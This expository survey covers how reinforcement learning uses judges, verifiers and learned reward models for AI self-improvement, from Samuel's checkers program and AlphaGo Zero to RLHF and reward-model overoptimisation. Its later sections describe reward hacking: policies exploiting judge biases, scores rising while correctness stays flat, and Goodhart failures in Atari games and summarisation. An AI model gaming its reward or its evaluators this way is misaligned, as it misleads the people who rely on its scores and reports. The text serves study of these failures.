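# Self-Improvement Through Better Judges and Reward Models in Reinforcement Learning

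## Judges, reward models and the idea of self-improvement

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, something scores the action, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it in the later stages of training, where the score often comes from a second model that has learned to assess text. This may allow AI to improve itself. If a model can learn to assess text better, its scores can be used to train a model that may assess text better still.

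*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for wanting such a loop. Expert-labelled data is scarce and expensive, and human feedback may stop being informative once a model matches the people who supervise it. The main risk is that, past that point, people are poorly placed to notice when the model's assessments are wrong.

### Policies, rewards and updates

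A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model, the action is usually a whole response, so the policy is the model itself, which gives a probability to each response it might write to a prompt. Suppose the prompt is "A train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:05. How long is the journey?" and there are two candidate answers. Answer A is "2 hours 25 minutes." Answer B is "From 14:40 to 16:40 is two hours, and from 16:40 to 17:05 is 35 minutes, so the journey takes 2 hours 35 minutes." Answer B shows its working but is wrong. Suppose also that the policy initially gives each answer a probability of one half.

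A reward is a number that measures how good an action was. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) starts with a thermostat that gets a reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A thermometer can measure temperature, but no instrument can measure whether an essay is good, so language model training often replaces the fixed reward function with a learned model. It also usually gives one reward to the entire response instead of one to each step.

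In each update, the policy generates several responses to a prompt and the scorer gives each a reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters, the numerical weights that determine its behaviour, so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely. If response A earns 1 and response B earns 0, the average is 0.5, so A has an "advantage" of +0.5 and B has one of −0.5. The change in the parameters θ is proportional to the advantage times ∇ log π(y|x), the direction in parameter space that makes response y to prompt x more probable. Training repeats this over thousands or even millions of batches.

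Simpler methods can use the same scores. In rejection sampling, developers keep only the best-scored responses and train the model to imitate them. Direct alignment methods use preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt with one marked as better. They raise the probability of the better response relative to the other.

Most recipes also subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, because training on reward alone can damage the broad abilities a language model already has. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this movement. It is the sum, over all responses y, of π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)], where π is the trained policy and π₀ is the starting one, and it is zero when the two are identical. If training shifts the split between responses A and B from 50:50 to 90:10, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37.

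Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert derives the ideal solution, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). If responses A and B start equally likely, β is 0.5, and the rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, then A ends up with 88 per cent of the probability. If the rewards are swapped, B does. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but which responses become more likely depends on the scorer.

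### Reward models, judges and verifiers

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, without giving reasons. It is typically trained on many pairs of responses that people have compared. It might give A 0.4 and B 1.1 because those people tended to prefer answers that show their working.

A judge is a language model, either prompted or specially trained, that assesses a response in words and then gives a score or a preference. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat ability. Under this prompt, the judge must compare two answers impartially on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, without being swayed by their length or order, and explain its reasoning briefly before giving a verdict (A, B or a tie). Given the two journey times, a careful judge would redo the subtraction, find 25 minutes between 16:40 and 17:05, and pick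 A, while a careless one would pick B because it includes a worked solution and A is only a number.

A verifier decides whether an answer is correct. Here, a few lines of code could do this by comparing the final figure with a stored "2 hours 25 minutes", ignoring the explanation, and giving A a 1 and B a 0. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, use "verifier" only for evaluators with guarantees of soundness and call learned or prompted evaluators without such guarantees "judges". Other authors also call a language model a verifier when it gives the right-or-wrong verdict, and the word has that wider sense below.

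When a prompt has no stored answer to compare with, a judge can score the response against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often weighted. Lambert includes a ten-item rubric for a museum curator's request for five obscure artifacts to exhibit. Some items are hard rules, such as naming exactly five distinct artifacts, and others are looser principles, such as using engaging language. Another scheme gives essential, important and optional criteria weights from 1 to 5 and subtracts 1 or 2 for common mistakes. A rubric breaks one vague question into several narrower ones, but the judge still has to answer each of them, and some, such as whether the language is engaging, are still matters of opinion.

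Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability. Formal verifiers such as proof checkers come first, followed by feedback from running code, then learned judges and reward models, and finally a model's own confidence or consistency. The more reliable evaluators cover fewer tasks; a proof checker handles only formal proofs, for example, while a learned judge can score any output. In their reading of the literature, the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows the same ranking, though they describe this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. If they are right, better judges matter most on tasks where no program can check the answer, which are also the tasks where it is hardest to tell whether a judge has improved.

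### A loop of four claims

The case for self-improvement through better judges comes down to four claims, each of which feeds the next:

1. Judging a response is easier than producing a good one.
2. Better judging gives a better training signal.
3. Training on that signal improves the policy.
4. The improved policy is also a better judge.

If all four conditions continue to hold, the loop can run again from a higher starting point. The rest of the text covers the experimental evidence on whether they do.

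In some fields, judging work is clearly easier than producing it. A program that took days to write can be tested in seconds. Researchers measure this advantage with the generation-verification gap, the gain in quality from keeping or upweighting the responses that a verifier rates highly. But the advantage depends on the task and the judge, and it can be absent. A model that can draft a plausible research plan cannot necessarily tell whether the plan is sound. Chen and colleagues cite SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR and labelled with the reviewers' scores for soundness. Twelve leading models showed a pervasive bias towards optimism when they assessed the proposals.

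A more accurate judge may not provide a better training signal. Developers usually measure a judge on a fixed collection of responses, but training keeps changing the responses that the judge must score. A judge that is right 90 per cent of the time on the collection could provide a worse reward than one that is right 85 per cent of the time, if the first judge makes systematic mistakes that the policy can learn to exploit, such as overrating worked solutions.

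Even a correct reward does not guarantee a better policy. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin on models that write code, in which the reward was a genuine pass-or-fail check. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes nearly to zero, and KL-type penalties did not prevent it. Faulty judging cannot explain the collapse, which shows that optimisation can fail on its own.

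The last claim is what makes training a loop, but the standard recipe does not rely on it. The standard recipe keeps the reward model fixed while the policy changes, so nothing the policy learns affects the scoring. Self-rewarding language models, introduced in 2024, use one model to both write and judge responses, so what the model learns can also change how it judges. However, Chen and colleagues note that a generator and an evaluator with the same weights tend to have the same biases. A model that miscounts the minutes after 16:40 when it writes answer B may well miscount them again when it judges that answer.

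### Which kind of self-improvement

"Self-improvement" covers a good deal more than this loop. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, sort its uses in AI research into seven meanings, according to which parts of a system can change through learning. Both work at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, and Weston is a co-author of the 2024 work on self-rewarding models. Their classification, in condensed form:

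| Meaning | What the system can learn | Open issues |
|---|---|---|
| Classic parameter optimisation | Parameters | Inefficient use of data and compute; generalisation to unfamiliar data |
| Self-training on its own outputs or actions | Parameters, training data | Computational efficiency; reward hacking; reasoning that drifts away from human reasoning |
| Self-challenging, self-play and synthetic data | Parameters, training data | Quality, correctness and diversity of the tasks; generalisation beyond them |
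| Self-evaluation and self-reward | Parameters, training data, objective | Value alignment; reliability of self-generated judgments |
| Self-modification of algorithm or architecture | Parameters, objective, architecture, code | Efficiency; safety and correctness; interpretability of the changes |
| Recursive self-improvement | All five | Carrying out a vision that is still theoretical; safety |
| Metaphorical use | Unclear | Confusion over terms |

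The objective column of Weston and Foerster's table distinguishes self-reward from related categories. A model that practises calculating journey times against a stored answer key learns from its own outputs, but the key doesn't change. Weston and Foerster class training on such fixed or checkable rewards as self-training. A model that also writes the timetable questions is self-challenging, as is Absolute Zero, which generates its own problems without any human-written tasks. In self-reward, the system also supplies the standard of success. Its architecture and code stay fixed, which distinguishes self-reward from systems such as AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent that searches for better algorithms, and from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself.

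The category is still broad, including methods in which a model revises an answer without any training and methods in which a separate model gives the feedback. People can still be part of the process. Yang and colleagues require only that the loop run without continuous human supervision and that each round build on earlier ones, so the loop can use an outside reward model or verifier. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that many self-trained evaluators start from supervised training, human-written prompts or a judging format that people designed.

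Reliability and value alignment, the two open issues that Weston and Foerster list for self-reward, are different problems. Reliability is whether the judgments are correct by the standard in use, which anyone with a clock can check for journey times. Value alignment is whether people would endorse that standard. A judge could apply its rubric perfectly even if the rubric rewarded flattery. Chen and colleagues describe a related failure, in which a loop is stable and well grounded but pursues an objective no longer worth pursuing, and they argue that nothing measured inside the loop would reveal it. Weston and Foerster conclude that people should stay in the research process and improve AI together with AI systems, which they expect to be faster and safer than full autonomy. Their position paper supports the claim about speed with argument and past examples rather than an experiment.

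### Saturation and drift

Saturation is the state in which further rounds of the loop bring no improvement. If the judge comes to score all of the policy's answers alike, each score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the reward gives the update nothing to reinforce. Something similar happens without training in the Mirror Loop study, which Chen and colleagues summarise. Models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds, and the amount of change in content fell by 55 per cent. A single step of outside verification in the third round increased the amount of change again. The study measured how much the content changed, but not how much it improved.

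Drift is the growing gap between the judge's score and true quality as training goes on. It includes overoptimisation, where quality falls while the score climbs, and the milder case where quality stays the same. A common cause is reward hacking, which is raising the reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. Saturation shows up as a flat curve, but drift looks like success in the judge's scores, so detecting it requires a measure that the judge does not control. If a judge gives too much credit for visible working, training will produce more answers like B, and the average score will rise as the share of correct journey times falls. In a school mathematics experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), the share of answers that a judge passed rose from 72 to 94 per cent while the share that were correct stayed at 20 per cent.

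## Learned evaluators in game-playing programs, 1959 to 2017

Decades before language models, programs improved at board games by learning to evaluate positions. No computer can follow every line of play in checkers or Go to its end, so a program has to estimate how good an unfinished position is. Between 1959 and 2017, researchers found ways to improve those estimates through the program's own play, and the programs eventually beat the best human players. These methods relied on the rules of the game to determine who won, and essays and advice have no such rules.

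### Samuel's checkers program

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that a computer could learn, in 8 to 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who programmed it. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached with a weighted sum of terms, such as the difference in the number of pieces. It then worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best move, to get a "backed-up" score for the current position.

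To improve the weights, the program needed some sign that a score was wrong. Samuel saw that the only available measure of performance was the scoring formula he wanted to improve. He got around this problem by using look-ahead. The further ahead the program searches, the less the quality of the formula matters, so he treated the score backed up from later positions as more reliable. Suppose a position scores 4 at first and the backed-up score on the program's next turn is 7. The difference, which Samuel called delta, is +3. This suggests that the terms in the position's favour deserved more weight. The program recorded how often each term's sign agreed with delta's and set the weights from that record.

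During self-play, a copy called Alpha learned while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when play stopped, Beta took on Alpha's weights. After three losses, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of a dead end. In the first series of 28 games, play improved from very poor to a level that fairly good amateurs called "tricky but beatable", though Samuel described the learning as erratic.

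A scoring formula can be self-consistent and still be useless. In a footnote, Samuel gave the example of a program that counts the squares on the board. The count never changes, so delta is always zero and there is nothing to correct. As a safeguard, he fixed the weight on piece advantage by hand, calling it in effect one of the instructions that define the task. If the sign of that weight were reversed, the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers.

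In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) argue that this safeguard was too weak, because the adjustable weights could still cancel out the fixed one and the program got no reward for winning. Samuel saw the program get worse during long stretches of self-play. He thought it was stuck on a local peak, but Sutton and Barto suggest that it may have found scores that were consistent but had little to do with winning. Game results determined when Beta copied Alpha and when to reset a weight, but they never directly corrected the score of any position.

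In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel wrote that this kind of learning had been fast but soon reached a plateau. Even players below master level had found ways to steer a later version of the program into positions it played very badly.

### Temporal-difference learning and the critic

Samuel's comparison of successive scores grew into a general method called temporal-difference (TD) learning. Sutton (1988) calls the checkers program its earliest and best-known use. The method learns a value function V, which estimates the total future reward from each state. When the program moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it makes this update:

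V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + V(s′) − V(s)]

The term in square brackets is the TD error, and α sets the size of the step. Many versions also shrink V(s′) slightly so that distant rewards count for less. In a board game, the reward is usually zero until the end, and V can stand for the chance of winning. After the last position, the actual result, 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, replaces the next estimate.

Suppose that position A always leads to position B, that the program always loses from B, and that α is 0.1. The program starts with estimates of 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B. In the first game, the estimate for A moves a tenth of the way towards B's 0.7, to 0.52, and the estimate for B then moves a tenth of the way towards 0, to 0.63.

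| After game | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.630 |
| 2 | 0.531 | 0.567 |
| 3 | 0.535 | 0.510 |
| 4 | 0.532 | 0.459 |

A's estimate gets worse for three games because each update moves it toward B's estimate, which is also wrong. It starts to fall in the fourth game, once B's estimate has dropped below it, and with enough games both approach zero. Without the final result, B's estimate would stay at 0.7 and A's would rise to match it. The TD error would then be zero, although both positions are lost. Sutton and Barto make the general point that TD learning makes a value function consistent with itself, but something else must tie it to the true values.

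In 1983, Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson used the TD error to train a policy as well as an evaluator. In their design, now called actor-critic, the critic learns the value function and the actor chooses actions. If an action turns out better than the critic estimated, the error is positive and the actor becomes more likely to choose that action again. A negative error makes the action less likely. They tested the design on balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the only outside feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of its track. That signal could come long after the mistake that caused the failure, but the critic's estimates gave the actor feedback at every step.

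### TD-Gammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) applied TD learning to backgammon with a neural network that played both sides. On each turn, the network estimated the expected result of every legal move and played the one it rated highest. The TD error then adjusted the network's weights, with a share of each error passing back to earlier positions. The weights started random, so early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. Every game still eventually produced a winner, and that result was used to correct the network's estimates.

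A network given only the raw board position matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program trained on expert games, after 200,000 training games. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features. Version 1.0 of the resulting program lost by 13 points over 51 games against leading players. Version 2.1, with more training and a short search, lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games.

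The program also changed how experts play. For 30 years, nearly all of them had played certain opening rolls by "slotting", which risks a piece to gain a strong point quickly, and a program trained to copy expert opinion would have learned to do the same. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, which top players tried in tournaments and then adopted almost universally.

TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is too coarse for choosing between moves at master level. It still chose well because the positions it compared differed by only one move, so the errors in their estimates were similar and largely cancelled out. A judge comparing two responses can benefit in the same way, but only from errors that affect both, so a bias towards worked solutions does not cancel out when only one response shows its working.

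The dice also helped by pushing play into a wide range of positions, because results correct the value function only in positions the program plays. Tesauro warned that in games without chance, self-play can settle into a narrow set of positions and produce a "horrible strategy" that still looks consistent. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.

### Policy iteration and AlphaGo Zero

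TD-Gammon's learning resembles policy iteration, a classic procedure that repeats two steps. Policy evaluation estimates how well the current policy does from each position, and policy improvement then uses those estimates to choose better moves. Suppose a policy always plays move X in some position and wins 40 per cent of the time, while move Y would lead to a position from which it wins 55 per cent. Switching to Y improves the policy there and raises the value of every earlier position that leads there, so the estimates need updating before the next improvement. Against a fixed opponent, in a game small enough to calculate exactly (Go is far too large), no round makes the policy worse and the process ends at an optimal policy.

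AlphaGo Zero, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2017, approximates both steps with a neural network and a search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network that takes a board position and gives two outputs: a probability p for each move, and a value v that estimates the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations:

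1. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly picks the move with the highest sum of its average value so far and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves to which the network gives a high probability and smaller for moves that the search has already tried often.
2. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates that position's value and the probabilities of the moves from it.
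3. The new value updates the averages for all the moves that led there.

The search gives each move a probability π that rises with the number of times it has tried that move. Suppose the network initially gives move X a probability of 0.6 and move Y 0.3, but positions a few moves after X turn out to have low values. The simulations shift towards Y, and the search ends with 0.25 for X and 0.7 for Y, which become the network's new training targets. Each value estimate is no more accurate than before, but the search has combined hundreds of them from further into the game, and the rules score any finished game it reaches. Samuel had relied on the same property of look-ahead.

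Training minimises the following loss:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, +1 or −1, so the first term moves the value estimate towards that result. The second term shifts the network's move probabilities towards those from the search, and the third discourages large weights. The next search starts from better probabilities and values. DeepMind (2017) describes each round as a small improvement that raises the quality of the self-play games, which makes the networks more accurate.

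Search greatly improved play even after training. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75 per cent chance of winning, the final network scored 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search and 5,185 with search. An earlier, smaller run started from random play and generated 4.9 million games in about three days. It produced a program that won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

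Two parts of the training process tested learned estimates against real results. A new network could generate training games only if it won more than 55 per cent of a 400-game match against the current best network. The program also resigned games that it rated as lost, to save computation. The developers had it play 10 per cent of games to the end to measure how often resigning was a mistake, and they set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5 per cent of resigned games were winnable.

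Later in 2017, DeepMind extended the approach to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a program called AlphaZero. Silver and Sutton (2025) write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AlphaZero discovered fundamentally new strategies and that its gains from larger networks, more play and longer thinking time were "potentially unlimited".

### Predicting success and defining it

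A value function and a reward model can each be a neural network that outputs a single number, but a value function predicts a result that the rules of the game determine. If AlphaGo Zero gives a position a value of 0.8 and then loses, the training data contain a −1 that contradicts the estimate, and more play produces more such corrections.

A reward model also starts as a predictor, usually of which response people would prefer. Once it supplies the reward, though, its score defines success. If it overrates an answer with a wrong journey time, nothing later in the run contradicts that score. Some language model recipes also train a critic, but it learns to predict the reward model's scores, including the mistaken ones.

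A game's rules do not guarantee a worthwhile goal either. People chose winning as the aim of Go, and Samuel's program would have pursued losing just as readily. Developers can find and correct a reward model's errors by collecting new human comparisons or testing it on questions with known answers, but those corrections come from outside the self-improvement loop. A language model that judges its own answers without such checks is closer to Samuel's program than to AlphaGo Zero, because its scores need only be consistent with one another.

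### The argument for rewards from the environment

Silver led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton helped develop both TD learning and the actor-critic design. In their 2025 paper, they argue that human judgement limits what AI can learn. They say an expert who rates a response before anyone has acted on it is "prejudging" it, and that a system trained on such ratings cannot discover strategies the expert undervalues. They propose "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences in the environment, such as exam results for a language tutor or sleep and resting heart rate for a health assistant. A person's report can also be grounded if it describes a consequence, such as how a cake tasted, rather than an expert's prediction from the recipe.

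Silver and Sutton's main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence for grounded rewards in formal mathematics, but in that field software can determine whether a proof is valid, much as the rules of Go determine who won. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the game-playing systems never extended to open-ended problems with many, seemingly ill-defined rewards. Samuel had chosen checkers partly because its rules are definite, and he noted that many economically important problems lack such rules.

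Writing and advice are hard cases for their proposal. Sales or likes could serve as a reward for stories, but they measure popularity more than quality. Advice about changing careers has consequences, but they can take years to appear, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog essay written in reply, accepts that AI systems need signals from what actually happened, but objects that a theory centred on reward leaves out one of the main ways people learn, which is from one another through language.

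For broad goals, Silver and Sutton propose a neural network that would choose and combine signals to suit what the user wants, and adjust over time to the user's feedback. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. They expect this to correct many badly chosen rewards, but they offer no guarantee and no experimental test. The network is again a learned reward function, with the advantage that it keeps receiving new evidence. For a letter or a piece of advice, however, the earliest evidence is whether the user was pleased, and flattery can also please people. For tasks like these, developers have largely relied on reward models trained on human preferences.

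## Reward models learned from people and their overoptimisation, 2017 to 2022

It is hard to write a program that scores a backflip, but most people can watch two attempts and say which is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such comparisons to train a reward model, and OpenAI later applied the method to language models. By 2022 researchers had measured how far they could train a policy on a reward model before quality fell.

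### Fitting scores to choices

Christiano and colleagues trained a policy to control a simulated robot or play an Atari video game. People watched pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to give rewards that agreed with their choices, and the policy trained on those rewards. The judging, reward learning and policy training ran at the same time, so people kept judging the policy's latest behaviour. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

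The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links scores to choices. If a reward model gives two responses the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers B is:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A)))]

Only the difference between the two scores affects the predicted preference, as with Elo ratings in chess. In the earlier journey-time example, the reward model gave 0.4 to answer A, which was correct, and 1.1 to answer B, which showed its working but was wrong. The difference is 0.7, so the predicted probability that a person prefers B is 1/(1 + e^−0.7), or about 67 per cent. Adding 10 to both scores would not change that probability.

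Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. This loss is 0.40 if the person picks B. If they pick A, it is 1.10, and the update changes the scores more. If eight people in ten choose B, the total loss is lowest when B's score exceeds A's by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The calculation does not use the true length of the journey, so if B's working persuades most people, a perfectly fitted reward model will give the wrong answer the higher score.

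The method needed little human effort. In a set of simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

### From video clips to text

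Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons of summaries, fitted a reward model with the same formula, and used it to train the policy. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters 61 per cent of the time over those written by Reddit users. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, which had only imitated human summaries, 43 per cent of the time.

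OpenAI then extended the method to general instructions with InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors write good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them.
2. Contractors rank between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learns to predict which response in each pair ranked higher.
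3. The policy trains on the reward model's scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from the model produced in step 1.

Contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues note that training the reward model and then training the policy against it can be repeated, using new comparisons of the latest policy's responses. In practice, most of their comparisons were of responses from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

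The reward models correctly predicted the choices of contractors whose rankings they had trained on 72 per cent of the time, and those of a separate group 70 per cent of the time, close to the 73 per cent rate at which contractors agreed with each other. Average accuracy can hide a consistent bias. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits. When an edit also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76 per cent of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 63 per cent of the time. Their trained policies wrote longer summaries, which accounted for part of the apparent improvement, though people still preferred the larger policy's summaries after a correction for length.

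### Recursive reward modeling

Comparisons only work if people can tell which response is better, and few people could do that for two pieces of machine code or two plans for a large computer network. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modeling to extend human judgement to such tasks. People first train agent 1 on a task they can evaluate unaided. Agent 1 then helps them evaluate agent 2, which learns a harder task, and in general agent k−1 helps people evaluate agent k.

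If agent 2 is learning to write fantasy novels, a person would need days to read and assess each draft. Agent 1 could help by summarising the plot, checking the grammar, tracing how the characters develop and commenting on the prose. These tasks are narrower than writing a novel, and people can train agent 1 to do them with ordinary reward modeling. The person still judges the novel, but with much more help.

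The scheme assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it, which is the first of the four claims behind the self-improvement loop. Leike and colleagues support this with an analogy from computer science. With known methods, finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long, but checking a proposed trip is quick. As an exception, they note that evaluating a bare yes or no can be as hard as answering the question, although asking for an explanation usually makes the evaluation easier.

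Leike and colleagues discuss two weak points in their proposal. First, people have to divide the evaluation into parts, and if they leave out some aspect of the result, the next agent may change that aspect in any direction. Second, the human share of the work shrinks at each level, and small mistakes by agent 1 could cause larger ones in agent 2 and still larger ones in agent 3. They call it an open question whether errors build up like this or training can correct them along the way.

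### A test of model-written critiques

Four years later, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested one part of this idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to point out flaws in short summaries that each covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Contractors then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the best model.

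Contractors given critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. They criticised 78 per cent of the model-written summaries, compared with 54 per cent without help, and rated the summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, down from 5.6. To check whether they were just accepting bad criticisms, the researchers had other contractors write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Readers with critiques found the planted flaw 45 per cent of the time, and readers without them 27 per cent. The people who had written the flawed summaries judged a similar share of the criticisms valid in both conditions, 71 and 73 per cent.

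Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but that the models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. This is encouraging for self-improvement because it suggests that judging can improve as fast as writing. They were cautious because results on four artificial tasks were less clear and they did not know whether the trend would hold under reinforcement learning.

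They also asked whether a model can explain every flaw it can detect. The model wrote two summaries, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. First, they kept the summary the model rated less likely to be flawed. Second, they had the model critique each summary and a person rate how serious the criticisms were, then kept the summary with the milder critique. Choosing by the model's ratings gave better summaries than choosing by its critiques, and the difference was about as large in bigger models as in smaller ones.

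Larger models may therefore still have relevant knowledge that does not appear in their critiques. Another, less interesting explanation is that a model might recognise the style of a contractor whose summaries tend to have flaws. On two of the artificial tasks, adding numbers and answering reading-comprehension questions, the critiques did better than the ratings. The result matters for training because a person can check a written critique against the text but has to take a bare rating on trust.

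The experiment supports only the claim that AI help can improve human evaluation. Saunders and colleagues did not train a policy on the assisted judgements. The summaries were also fairly easy to evaluate, taking people up to about ten minutes each, and the researchers warn that the benefit might not carry over to harder tasks.

### When the reward model stops being a good guide

All of these plans use a learned score as a target, which makes Goodhart's law a concern. The law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Christiano and colleagues saw an example in the video game Pong. In one test, a program that knew the true game score stood in for the people and made all its comparisons at the start of training. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely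 long, repetitive rallies. Leike and colleagues reproduce a similar result from other Atari games. Researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it. The reward model's score rose while the real game score fell sharply.

The same thing happened with text. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarising policies on one reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked people to rate the summaries. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this as the usual pattern with a fixed reward model, whose score almost always rises while quality as judged by people improves at first and then often declines.

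Mapping the whole curve would take far more human ratings than researchers could afford, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a model. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard and treated its score as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They kept 10 per cent of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

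They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. No training takes place, but the selection still shifts the distribution of responses. Its KL divergence from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward, measured from its starting value, closely followed these formulas:

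- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

Researchers fit the positive coefficients a and b to the data separately for each method. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

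For example, if a is 1 and b is 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, the curve peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 and n is about 147. Its height there is a²/(4b), or 1.

| Responses sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

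In this example, the response the proxy ranks highest out of 60,000 is barely better than the one it ranks highest out of four. With around 24 million responses, the gold reward would return to its starting value. The reinforcement learning curve also rises and falls, with its peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

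Averages like these hide a lot of noise. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which is correct. With 100, it was a description of a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score than the sponge but a lower gold score. With 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold model therefore also makes mistakes, and the experiment measures how far the proxy departs from that model rather than from the truth.

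### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores and were harder to overoptimise. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while the coefficient b fell steadily. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although one might expect a larger policy to find the reward model's mistakes sooner. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger policies.

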